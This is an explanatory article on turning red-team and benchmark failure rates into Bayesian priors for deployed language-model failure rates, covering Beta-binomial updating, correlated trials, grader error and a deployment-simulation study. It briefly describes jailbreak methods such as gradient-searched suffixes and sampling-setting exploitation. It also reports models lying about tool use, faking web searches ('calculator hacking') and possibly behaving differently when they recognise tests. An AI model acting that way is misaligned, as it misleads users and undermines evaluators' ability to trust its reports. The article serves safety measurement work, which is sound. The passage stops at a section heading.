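# Turning red-team and evaluation failure rates into priors for deployed model behavior

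## What does it mean to turn a test failure rate into a prior?

A large language model is a program that writes text, and increasingly carries out tasks on a computer, in reply to a prompt. Before releasing a model, a company tests it for unwanted behavior, such as helping with violence or claiming to have done work it has not done. The *test failure rate* is the share of test trials that a grader, either a person or another model, marks as failures.

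The people who decide on a release need a different quantity, the *deployed failure rate*, which is the share of real uses in which the released model will fail in the same way. Nobody can observe this rate before release, but a developer can write down a probability distribution over it, assigning one probability to rates below 1 in 10,000, another to rates above 1 in 1,000, and so on. A distribution fixed before any deployment data arrive is a *prior*.

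Turning a test failure rate into a prior means using a stated rule to set the prior's center and width from the test counts. The arithmetic takes one line, but it is hard to judge whether the test prompts resemble the prompts users will send. That resemblance depends on how the testers chose the test prompts.

### Where the counts come from

In a benchmark evaluation, every model answers the same set of prompts, which the developer wrote or collected in advance. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, staff often build such a set after finding a failure, then run it on each new model to see whether the failure is becoming rarer.

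In red-teaming, people or programs search for prompts that make a model misbehave, adapting each attempt to the result of the last. The search can be very large. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied a family of models in July, OpenAI reports spending more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable ways of getting past a model's refusals.

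Tests on past production prompts start from conversations that real users had with an earlier model, and the failure rate depends heavily on how the developer picks those conversations. For one benchmark in the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI chose cases that its existing models had handled badly, and it warns that the resulting error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) instead drew user messages uniformly at random from recent ChatGPT traffic and had the unreleased model write the next reply. They call this method deployment simulation.

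Published results often mix these sources. OpenAI's safety summary for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, described better responses to a combined set of challenging requests from production and human red-teamers. A failure rate over such a mixture doesn't obviously correspond to any failure rate in ordinary use.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Drug regulators have long faced a similar problem when using evidence from one group of patients to draw conclusions about another. The definitions in the FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) carry over almost unchanged. The prior is the probability distribution for an unknown quantity before a study. The *likelihood* gives the probability of the study's results for each possible value of that quantity. The *posterior* is the distribution after the study,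 and Bayes' theorem yields it by multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the total probability is 1.

Whether a distribution is a prior or a posterior depends on the study. A developer starts with a distribution over the failure rate and updates it with test results to get a posterior. On release day, that posterior becomes the prior for the deployment. Similarly, in an example from the FDA, the main analysis of the late-stage trial of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infection, formally included data from an earlier, mid-stage trial of the same product.

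For failure counts, the calculation has an exact and very simple form. Call the failure rate p. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the likelihood of seeing y failures is proportional to

p^y × (1 − p)^(n − y).

A convenient prior for a rate is the *Beta distribution*, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. Two positive numbers, a and b, fix its shape, and its density is proportional to

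p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1).

Multiplying the two expressions only adds the exponents, so the result is another Beta distribution. This is the Beta-binomial rule:

**a Beta(a, b) prior and y failures in n trials give a Beta(a + y, b + n − y) posterior.**

With a Beta(a, b) prior and y failures in n tests, the posterior mean failure rate is (a + y) / (a + b + n). *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives this rule, with successes in place of failures, as the simplified "textbook" model of language-model reliability. The paper uses it as a baseline for more elaborate methods and limits it to a single domain where the prior is precisely known.

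Under this rule, *a* and *b* act like counts of imagined earlier failures and successes, which statisticians call *pseudo-counts*. A Beta(2, 998) prior has the same effect as having already seen 2 failures in 1,000 trials. The sum *a* + *b* is the amount of evidence in the prior, measured in trials.

A developer with no earlier information still has to choose a and b. One common choice is the *Jeffreys prior*, Beta(1/2, 1/2). It adds half a failure and half a success to the data, the weight of one trial, so the mean after K failures in N trials is (K + 1/2) / (N + 1). Williams and colleagues used this formula to convert all their counts into forecasts. The formula never gives a forecast of exactly zero, which their preregistered logarithmic scoring rule would have given an infinite penalty if even one failure appeared.

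The Jeffreys prior is a starting point, but it poorly describes anyone's beliefs about a commercial chatbot. Its mean is 50%, and it puts only about 6% of its probability on failure rates below 1%. The FDA cautions that priors meant to be uninformative can place weight on values known to be unlikely, with a large effect on the estimates when data are thin. The effect fades with hundreds of trials and a fair number of failures, but some of it remains when there are very few failures, as the example below shows.

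### Two failures in a thousand trials

Suppose that testers run 1,000 trials and the grader marks 2 as failures. The test failure rate is 0.2%. Starting from the Jeffreys prior, the rule gives

Beta(1/2 + 2, 1/2 + 998) = Beta(2.5, 998.5).

The mean is 2.5 / 1,001, or about 0.25%. The central 95% *credible interval*, which contains the unknown rate with 95% probability, runs from about 0.04% to 0.64%. Even with a thousand trials, the top of the interval is about fifteen times the bottom, because that ratio depends mainly on the number of failures, and there were only two.

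The starting prior still affects the estimate. A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, would raise the mean from 0.25% to 0.30%. If the testers had seen 200 failures, the two priors would have given means of 20.0% and 20.1%.

If the developer uses Beta(2.5, 998.5) unchanged as the prior for deployment, it carries as much weight as 1,001 real uses. If 20 of the first 1,000 real replies are then failures, ten times the test rate, the updated mean is 22.5 / 2,001, or about 1.1%. This is roughly halfway between the failure rates in testing and in deployment, which is the right compromise only if the two sets of trials are equally relevant.

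### The assumption behind the interval

The interval from 0.04% to 0.64% is valid for the deployed failure rate only if the 1,000 trials are independent draws from real use. Real use includes the prompts, the earlier turns of the conversation, the tools available to the model and the developer's instructions in the product.

Trials can be less independent than they look. Testers often sample several replies to each prompt, so 1,000 trials may consist of 100 prompts with ten replies each. If failures among replies to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the standard correction for clustered samples divides 1,000 by 1 + 9 × 0.5. This gives an *effective sample size*, the number of independent trials that would provide as much evidence, of about 180. The point estimate stays near 0.2%, but an interval that accounts for the correlation is much wider.

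A biased choice of prompts is a worse problem, because it shifts the center of the prior. In the GPT-5.6 card, GPT-5.6 Sol gave disallowed sexual content in 5.2% of trials on the benchmark of hard production cases. The deployment simulation, which sampled ChatGPT conversations uniformly, forecast a rate of about 0.07% of replies, roughly 75 times lower. Both figures were produced before release, using prompts that real users wrote. Applying the Beta-binomial rule to the benchmark count would give a distribution centered around 5%, and a larger benchmark would only narrow it around that value.

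Uniform sampling narrows the gap between test data and deployed use but doesn't close it. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, temporary chats, API traffic and conversations with file attachments, and they used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They describe their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled. A prior from such data applies only to that kind of use, and extending it to business customers, for example, requires another assumption.

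### Failures per what?

Before counting anything, the developer has to choose a denominator for the failure rate, such as replies, conversations, users or days. Statisticians call this the *unit of exposure*, the unit of use in which a failure can occur. Williams and colleagues count per reply. Their grader labels only the model's last turn, and they report failures per 100,000 assistant turns.

Failure rates per reply and per conversation can differ widely, and there is no fixed conversion between them. If 0.25% of replies fail, independently of one another, the chance of at least one failure in a ten-reply conversation is 1 − (0.9975)^10, or about 2.5%. If failures cluster completely, so that an affected conversation goes wrong in every reply, only 0.25% of conversations contain one. Real traffic lies somewhere between, and finding where requires a record of which replies came from the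 same conversation, not just a count of failed replies.

If failures are independent and each reply has exactly a 0.25% chance of failing, someone who reads 300 replies in a month has a 53% chance of seeing at least one failure. Averaging over the whole Beta(2.5, 998.5) distribution, instead of using only its mean, lowers the figure to about 48%. This is because many users would see no failures at the low rates in the distribution, while the high rates cannot push anyone's chance above 100%. This is one practical reason to keep the full distribution instead of a single number.

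The unit being counted also matters. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reports an AI agent's results on 27 web-search questions from the GAIA benchmark. The agent passed 17 in a single run. After estimating a separate Beta posterior for each question, the paper finds that the most probable number of questions with a pass rate above 90% is only 6. The first number counts successful attempts, while the second counts questions the agent answers dependably. Someone who will ask a question only once may care about either.

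Once the unit is a reply, the expected number of failures is the number of replies times the failure rate. At an illustrative volume of 10 million replies a day, a rate of 0.25% gives 25,000 expected failures a day, and the 95% interval for the rate gives a range of about 4,200 to 64,000. If failures cluster, that changes which users see them but not the expected total. For an actual release, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns would violate its harassment policy, which is about 860 violations a day at the same volume. The forecast covers what the model writes, so any filter that blocks replies would reduce the number of violations users see.

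Volume also explains why a model can do well in testing and still fail many times in deployment. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts evaluations on thousands of examples with deployed models that might process billions of queries every day. A failure that occurs once in a million replies has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a 1,000-trial test, but at a billion replies a day it would occur a thousand times daily.

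### When test prompts differ from real ones

Few test sets are random samples of future use, so developers seldom get to apply the Beta-binomial rule as it stands. They have three remedies, which can be combined:

- **Reweighting:** the developer estimates a failure rate for each kind of prompt and averages these rates in the proportions in which the kinds occur in real traffic.
- **Discounting:** the developer keeps the test results but makes each trial count for less than a real use, for instance with a *power prior*, which raises the likelihood of the test data to a power between 0 and 1.
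- **Expert elicitation:** the developer asks people who know the model and its users for their own probabilities, under a fixed procedure for obtaining and combining the answers.

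## What does a red-team or evaluation failure rate measure?

Reweighting, discounting and expert elicitation all start from a test failure rate, which depends on the test as well as the model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists the other factors: the procedure for eliciting failures, the rule for scoring replies, the threat model (who the imagined attacker is and what they want) and the sampling protocol. Changing any of these changes the rate, even if the model stays the same. Before turning a rate into a prior, a developer has to know which choices produced it and how much each one differs from ordinary use.

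### How the number of attempts changes the rate

Red-teamers usually report an *attack success rate*. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that, despite its name, this is the share of harmful goals the attacker achieves, possibly after many tries at each, rather than the share of attacks that succeed.

A published comparison tested two ways of jailbreaking Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which searches for a suffix that gets a harmful prompt past the model's refusals, succeeded on 31% of prompts. Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings that control the model's random sampling, succeeded on 89%. But the testers drew one reply per prompt for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. For Generation Exploitation they drew 392, eight under each of 49 settings, and graded the one that a scoring model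 ranked as most harmful. A prompt that produces a harmful reply only 1% of the time has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99^392) of producing at least one in 392 tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues then sampled replies from Llama 2 themselves. With one reply per prompt, the attack success rate stayed near 20% under almost every setting. With 49 replies per prompt, the share of prompts with at least one harmful reply rose with the temperature, the setting that makes a model's word choices more random. Raising the temperature barely changed the average, but it gave many prompts that had almost no chance of a harmful reply a small one, and a prompt with a small chance on each try is much more likely to produce a harmful reply in 49 tries than in one.

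A deployed failure rate per reply corresponds to a single try, so a best-of-many rate is a poor center for the prior. It is also hard to convert to a per-reply rate. Suppose 89% of prompts produced at least one failure in 392 tries under one fixed setting. If all prompts are equally vulnerable, about 0.6% of replies fail. If 89% of the prompts fail on every try and the rest never fail, the per-reply rate is 89%. Any value in between is also possible. The testers could resolve this uncertainty by publishing the number of failed replies for each prompt.

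Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. *Conceptual coherence* means that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. Their example of a failure is a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. *Measurement validity* means that each rate accurately measures the quantity it stands for. They were writing about comparisons between models and between attacks, but the same conditions apply to building a prior from test data, because that involves comparing the test with real use.

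A failure rate can be invalid because some of the prompts don't ask for anything harmful. One widely used set of 160 "harmful" prompts includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the set's ten prompts about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that complying would clearly break the policy for one, be borderline for seven, and be clearly acceptable for two. The study that introduced the set had reported attack success above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but many of those successes may be answers that the policy allows.

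### Prompts, replies and campaigns

A test also needs a *trial unit*, the counterpart of the unit of exposure in deployment. Kaur illustrates this with Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model. Anthropic ran 328 held-out prompts and reported that in four cases the model's response was more harmful than a fixed refusal. If each prompt counts as one trial, the failure rate is 4 of 328, or 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%.

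However, Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, so the scoring covered 1,640 replies. Users receive individual replies, so the reply-level rate matters too. Kaur concludes that it can't be recovered, because the card gives the number of affected prompts but not the number of failed replies. If one bad reply was enough to flag a prompt, the four prompts produced between 4 and 20 bad replies, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. The card says that about half of the sampled replies went wrong in one of the four cases, which suggests that failures cluster within prompts.

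In adaptive red-teaming, an expert might send a hundred probes, adjusting each to the previous reply. Kaur counts the whole series as one trial because the probes are neither independent nor alike. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no information from the first. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse this kind of analysis in their own favor by counting each probe as a trial.

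Counting probes or counting campaigns can lead to very different priors. Suppose a developer runs ten campaigns of 100 probes each, and two campaigns end in a failure. Counting probes gives 2 failures in 1,000 trials and a mean rate of 0.25% from the Jeffreys prior. Counting campaigns gives 2 in 10 and a mean of about 23%. The 23% estimates the chance that a campaign of that length and skill succeeds. Using it for deployment also requires an estimate of how many such campaigns real attackers will mount, which the test cannot provide.

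### Correlated trials

Replies to the same prompt are not the only correlated trials. Benchmark writers often produce hundreds of prompts by paraphrasing a few dozen originals, and prompts from one original tend to fail together. The earlier correction for repeated replies covers this case too. Statisticians call its divisor the *design effect*. For n trials in groups of average size m, with correlation ρ between trials in the same group,

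design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With m = 25 prompts per family and a within-family correlation of ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so a benchmark of 1,000 prompts in 40 families gives about as much evidence as 294 independent prompts. The effective sample size can never exceed the number of families divided by ρ, here 400, so writing more paraphrases helps less and less, and only new families can raise the limit.

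In large groups of questions, even a slight correlation within groups greatly increases the number of questions needed to compare models. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) grouped the questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark, into its 14 subjects, with about 859 questions in each. For one pair of models, this raised the number of questions needed to tell them apart from 432 to 13,621. At this group size, a correlation of only about 0.04 produces that increase, a design effect of about 32.

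Kaur accepts using the reduced n in a binomial likelihood only as a rough approximation. The reduced n is usually not a whole number, which exact binomial intervals require, and it matches the variance of the failure count but not the rest of its distribution. A *beta-binomial model* describes the grouping directly. Each family of prompts has its own failure rate, these rates follow a Beta(a, b) distribution, and the correlation within a family is 1 / (a + b + 1). The Beta-binomial rule described earlier, despite its name, assumes a single rate for all trials.

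The two approaches can disagree considerably. For the 40 families of 25 prompts with ρ = 0.1 and an average failure rate of 1%, a binomial with n = 294 gives a 5.2% chance that the whole test shows no failures, while the beta-binomial model gives 0.7%. If all prompts were independent, the chance would be about 0.004%. Extra prompts in a family add little information about the average rate, but each is still another chance to see a first failure, and the reduced n leaves out most of those chances.

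Standard error bars can also be unreliable for grouped data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommended clustered standard errors, which widen an interval to allow for correlation within groups. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small test sets with beta-binomial grouping and found that neither ordinary nor clustered normal-approximation intervals contained the true rate as often as they should. Even with 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. For independent trials, they recommended the Wilson score interval, a better approximation for proportions, or a Beta posterior.

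Modeling the grouping helps little if ρ is a guess. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that many benchmarks draw on only two to ten sources, too few to estimate the variation between sources well, and that pilot studies are usually too small to estimate the correlation precisely enough to be useful. Kaur's reporting template accepts an upper bound on ρ instead, which is a cautious choice for a prior because it errs towards a wider distribution.

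### What repeated sampling adds

Sampling many replies to each prompt reveals failures that a single reply would miss. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) uses 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories, and samples 100 replies per prompt from each model at temperature zero. In a conventional benchmark run with three replies per prompt, two small open models had nearly identical safety scores, 0.978 for Google's Gemma 3N E4B and 0.989 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Under repeated sampling, their failure rates were 19.5% and 7.8%, respectively.

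Sampling depth, which Broadwater gives as the reason for the contrast, can't fully explain it. Averaging three replies per prompt instead of 100 makes the result noisier, but not systematically higher. Applying the benchmark's scoring rule to the label rates from the 9,000 replies gives about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS. Both are well below the scores from the short run, by more than chance would easily explain. Some other difference between the two runs, perhaps in the grading, probably contributed.

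The definition of failure mattered at least as much. Broadwater's grader, itself a language model, labeled a reply as a failure if it did not explicitly refuse a harmful request, even when it contained no harmful instructions. Incoherent replies also counted. The ratio between the two models changes more than fourfold across three definitions:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
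|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content only | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.3 |
| Harmful content or no explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Either of these, or incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

GPT-OSS's failure rate also varied with sampling temperature, from about 8% at zero to about 3% at 0.8, while the other models' rates changed little.

Broadwater multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to forecast incidents. For 100,000 queries, this gives about 19,500 failures for Gemma and 7,800 for GPT-OSS. Broadwater describes the formula as a first-order approximation that assumes independent replies and fixed operating conditions, and limits the estimates to the conditions tested. Because clustering doesn't change the expected total, as noted earlier, the forecast depends far less on independence than on the assumption that users' queries resemble the 90 test prompts, which came from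 a benchmark of safety and security risks. If only one real query in a thousand were like them, and the others never failed in this way, the forecast for Gemma would fall from 19,500 to about 20.

Repeated sampling also shows how failures are spread across prompts. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* applied its per-prompt Beta posteriors to GPT-4o mini's replies to 100 harmful prompts from the JailbreakBench benchmark. The model reliably refused most of them, but with probability 0.9 it refused at least one less than 2% of the time. An average over the 100 prompts would not show this, and the effect on the deployed failure rate depends almost entirely on how often users send similar prompts.

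These posteriors apply only to the prompts in the benchmark. Another thousand replies to the same prompts would make each prompt's rate more precise but add no information about prompts the testers didn't write. By the formula above, if replies to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, Broadwater's 9,000 replies provide as much evidence about new prompts of the same type as about 180 independent trials would.

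### How much a successful attack proves

An attack success rate does not measure how well the same attack would work against a model safe enough to release. Kaur accounts for this with two *elicitation rates*. q1 is the probability that the procedure elicits harm if the model is unsafe, and q0 is the probability that it elicits harm if the model's risk is acceptable. By Bayes' theorem, a successful campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by q1/q0, and an unsuccessful one multiplies them by (1 − q1)/(1 − q0).

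Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against an unsafe model with probability q1 = 0.9 and against a safe model with probability q0 = 0.1. A successful campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 9, and a failed campaign divides them by 9. If q0 is 0.85 instead, a successful campaign multiplies the odds by only 1.06, and five independent failed campaigns together divide them by about 7.6, less than a single failed campaign did before. If q0 is also 0.9, no result changes the odds. The success rate against an unsafe model is 90% in all three cases, so that rate alone doesn't show whether a test is very informative or worthless.

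The same reasoning can favor red-teaming over a fixed benchmark. In Kaur's illustration, each benchmark prompt elicits harm with probability 1 in 1,000 from an unsafe model and 1 in 2,000 from an acceptable one. About 4,400 prompts that elicit no harm would provide as much evidence as one unsuccessful red-team campaign with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.1. Kaur chose these rates to show the structure of the argument, not from measurements of a real procedure.

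Measuring q1 requires a *positive control*, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their red teams succeed against them. Estimating q0 is harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable, but an upper bound on q0 is enough to interpret an unsuccessful campaign cautiously. If the release candidate recognizes tests and behaves differently in them, the q1 measured on the reference model will be too high for the candidate.

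The same reasoning applies to a prior over a failure rate, which covers a range of hypotheses instead of two. The likelihood must give the probability of the red team's result at each possible deployed failure rate. If the red team can break almost any model, the likelihood of a success is nearly flat across those rates, and a success should hardly change the developer's distribution.

### Correcting for grader errors

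So far the failures have been whatever the grader marked as failures. Graders miss some real failures and flag some acceptable replies. Let θ be the true failure rate on the test, r the grader's *sensitivity* (the share of real failures it flags) and f its *false-positive rate* (the share of acceptable replies it flags). The expected flagged rate is

flagged rate = rθ + f(1 − θ),

and solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after a 1978 paper by two epidemiologists:

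θ = (flagged rate − f) / (r − f).

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, use this correction at Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of posts to estimate how often users see prohibited content. They show that false positives dominate when failures are rare. For example, if 100,000 replies have a true failure rate of 0.1%, a grader with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate flags 90 of the 100 real failures and about 100 of the 99,900 acceptable replies. The flagged rate is 0.19%, nearly twice the true rate, and more than half of the flags are wrong. The formula gives (0.0019 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or about 0.001, which matches the true rate.

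That works only if f is known very precisely. Suppose human reviewers check 1,000 acceptable replies and find that the grader wrongly flagged one. The estimate of f is 0.1%, with an exact 95% interval of about 0.003% to 0.56%. If f is at the low end, the corrected failure rate is 0.21%, and if f is at the high end, the corrected rate is negative. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction only when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the model's labels and human labels becomes large enough to be mistaken for a real trend.

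A grader with low sensitivity misses real failures, which pushes the reported rate down. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that automated graders for customer-facing transaction agents caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. It argues that a reported failure rate of 0% from such a grader puts no upper limit on the true rate without separate human labels. Asking the grader again helps little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that when language models rated the same items ten times, the ten ratings carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

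A grader's error rates can also differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail 50% of the time and a grader is 80% accurate on each. If the grader makes a different mix of false positives and false negatives on each system, their expected measured attack success rates can be 46% and 60%. They also cite a real case in which graders often mistook a distinctive safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error that was rare for other models. Reusing old estimates of r and f on a new model requires what *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls judge invariance, the assumption that the grader has the same r and f on both models. A developer can avoid this assumption by having people label a random sample of the new model's test replies.

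With those labels, a developer can skip the subtraction and include the grader's errors in the likelihood. The number of flagged replies is binomial with probability rθ + f(1 − θ), and r and f have Beta distributions based on the human labels. The estimate of θ can't be negative, and uncertainty about the grader widens the distribution for θ.

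## How well have pre-release tests predicted failure rates after release?

Even a perfectly graded test gives only the failure rate on its own prompts. To learn how close that rate is to the rate in deployment, a developer has to record a forecast before release and then measure the same kind of failure in real use. Alan Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024) proposes scoring developers on a simpler version of this task. A developer runs one set of tests and predicts the results of a second set without running it, and a judge grades the predictions. A developer who can't predict the second set probably can't predict real use either. Chan acknowledges that an earlier blog post briefly discussed the idea and that running more tests may be easier than predicting their results.

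The second set in Chan's scheme is still a test set. In their deployment simulation study, Williams and colleagues scored forecasts against real ChatGPT traffic.

### How deployment simulation works

As described earlier, the unreleased model writes the next reply to a uniform random sample of recent user messages, each with the conversation that led up to it. Three further steps turn these replies into a forecast and check it:

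1. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking, and add any that turn up to the list.
2. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehavior. The share of simulated replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
3. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare.

The simulation covers one reply per conversation, so it leaves out how users react to the new model and how the conversation then develops. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

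The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All were the "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before answering. Graders running on GPT-5 Thinking looked for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concern content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and the rest mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a tool call.

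Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made blind. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered a revised set on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They reconstructed the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 when the real rates already existed.

### Predicting the direction of change

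The study mainly compared the simulation's forecasts with those from Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's benchmark of hard production cases. The benchmark covers nine of the 20 content categories, which gives 27 comparisons across the three model changes. In 13 of them, the deployed rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, and Challenging Prompts in 7. Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes of this size.

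Three of the benchmark's six wrong forecasts were about extremist content. None of the four models failed any of the benchmark's extremism prompts, so it forecast no change each time, which the study counted as wrong. The deployed rate of extremist content went from 0.1 to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6 per 100,000 replies. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 of 10 and the benchmark 7 of 10, which is a much smaller lead on very few cases.

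For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the benchmark 9 times, so neither did much better than a coin toss. The simulation's advantage was in the larger changes, but a developer doesn't know before release which rates will move by a factor of 1.5.

### Predicting the size of the rate

The logarithms of the forecast and deployed rates had a correlation of 0.91 across 60 pairs of category and release. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the deployed rate. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the method, gives a median error of 1.5 times, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

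The correlation is less impressive than it looks because deployed rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from about 2 to more than 300 per 100,000 replies. Over a range that wide, any forecast that separates common failures from rare ones will correlate well with the deployed rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation, compared with 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's deployed rates. The median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both.

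The simulation is still a far better place to center a prior than the raw benchmark. The table shows both for GPT-5.4. The *deployment-to-test ratio* is the deployed failure rate divided by the test failure rate, so a test that predicted the deployed rate exactly would have a ratio of 1.

| Category | Challenging Prompts: failures | Simulation: forecast per 100,000 | Deployed rate per 100,000 | Ratio to Challenging Prompts | Ratio to simulation |
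|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1/60 | 1.2 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1/330 | 1.7 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1/150 | 1.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1/180 | 1.0 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 11.5 | 13.7 | 1/1,200 | 1.2 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 7.9 | 12.3 | 1/280 | 1.6 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 12.0 | 11.4 | undefined | 0.95 |
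| Extremism | 0.0% | 1.3 | 4.6 | undefined | 3.5 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1/350 | 0.7 |

In categories where the benchmark recorded any failures, its failure rate was 60 to 1,200 times the deployed rate. Dividing every benchmark rate by one typical factor wouldn't fix this, because the ratio varies twentyfold between categories and also between models within a category. For hate, the benchmark rate was about 1,030 times the deployed rate for GPT-5, 420 for GPT-5.1, 120 for GPT-5.2 and 150 for GPT-5.4.

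The simulation tended to underestimate failure rates. For GPT-5.4, five of the 20 forecasts were off by more than a factor of two, all of them too low. The worst was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the deployed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues write that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

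These errors are much larger than the statistical uncertainty in the counts. Suppose the GPT-5.4 simulation had about 200,000 replies, roughly the number of GPT-5.2 conversations in the study. The calculator hacking forecast is then based on about three flagged replies, and the Beta-binomial rule with a Jeffreys prior gives a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 4 per 100,000. The deployed rate was nearly nine times the top of that interval. Across all 20 categories, nearly half of the deployed rates fall outside intervals calculated this way, while sound 95% intervals would miss about one in 20. A prior built from the counts alone is therefore far too narrow, even when the prompts are a uniform sample of recent real traffic.

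### Did the simulation beat simpler forecasts?

For its formal tests, the study scored each forecast p against the K failures found in N real replies, using the average negative log-likelihood

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N.

Lower scores are better, and the expected score is lowest when p equals the true rate. The study averaged this score over categories without rescaling it, so common failures affect the average more than rare ones.

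The first test compared the simulation with the assumption that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Three categories account for most of the result, so the test is weak evidence in either direction. The simulation forecast that lying about tools would rise from 65 to 198 per 100,000, close to the deployed rate of 207. But it forecast that fabricated facts would fall from 268 to 127, when they rose to 322, and it missed calculator hacking. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average score.

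Williams and colleagues attribute the null result to two things. Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, so the old rates were already good predictions, and the simulation has a roughly fixed bias that hurts its predictions most where rates changed little. The simulation was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But looking only at those categories favors the simulation, because the old rate is off by at least that factor in all of them.

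The second test compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, after a formula fitted to earlier models had converted the benchmark scores into estimated deployed rates. The simulation scored better in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The p-value is the share of the 512 possible ways to assign signs to the nine score differences that favored the simulation at least as strongly as the actual result, which was 24 of them.

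Both results changed as the forecasts and the analysis changed:

| Stage | p-value against the previous model's rates | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, registered before anyone saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final analysis, after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The team made both corrections after seeing the outcomes. One fixed a programming error that had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts look worse than they were. The other fixed GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts, which had been entered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both weakened the case for the simulation, which is a reason to trust the team's honesty, but Williams and colleagues say the final p = 0.047 should not count as confirmatory.

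The first row matters most for a prior because only its forecasts existed before GPT-5.4 reached users. They did not significantly beat either alternative. A developer who already has measured rates for the previous model should probably start from those rates and use the simulation as evidence about which ones will change.

### Where the errors came from

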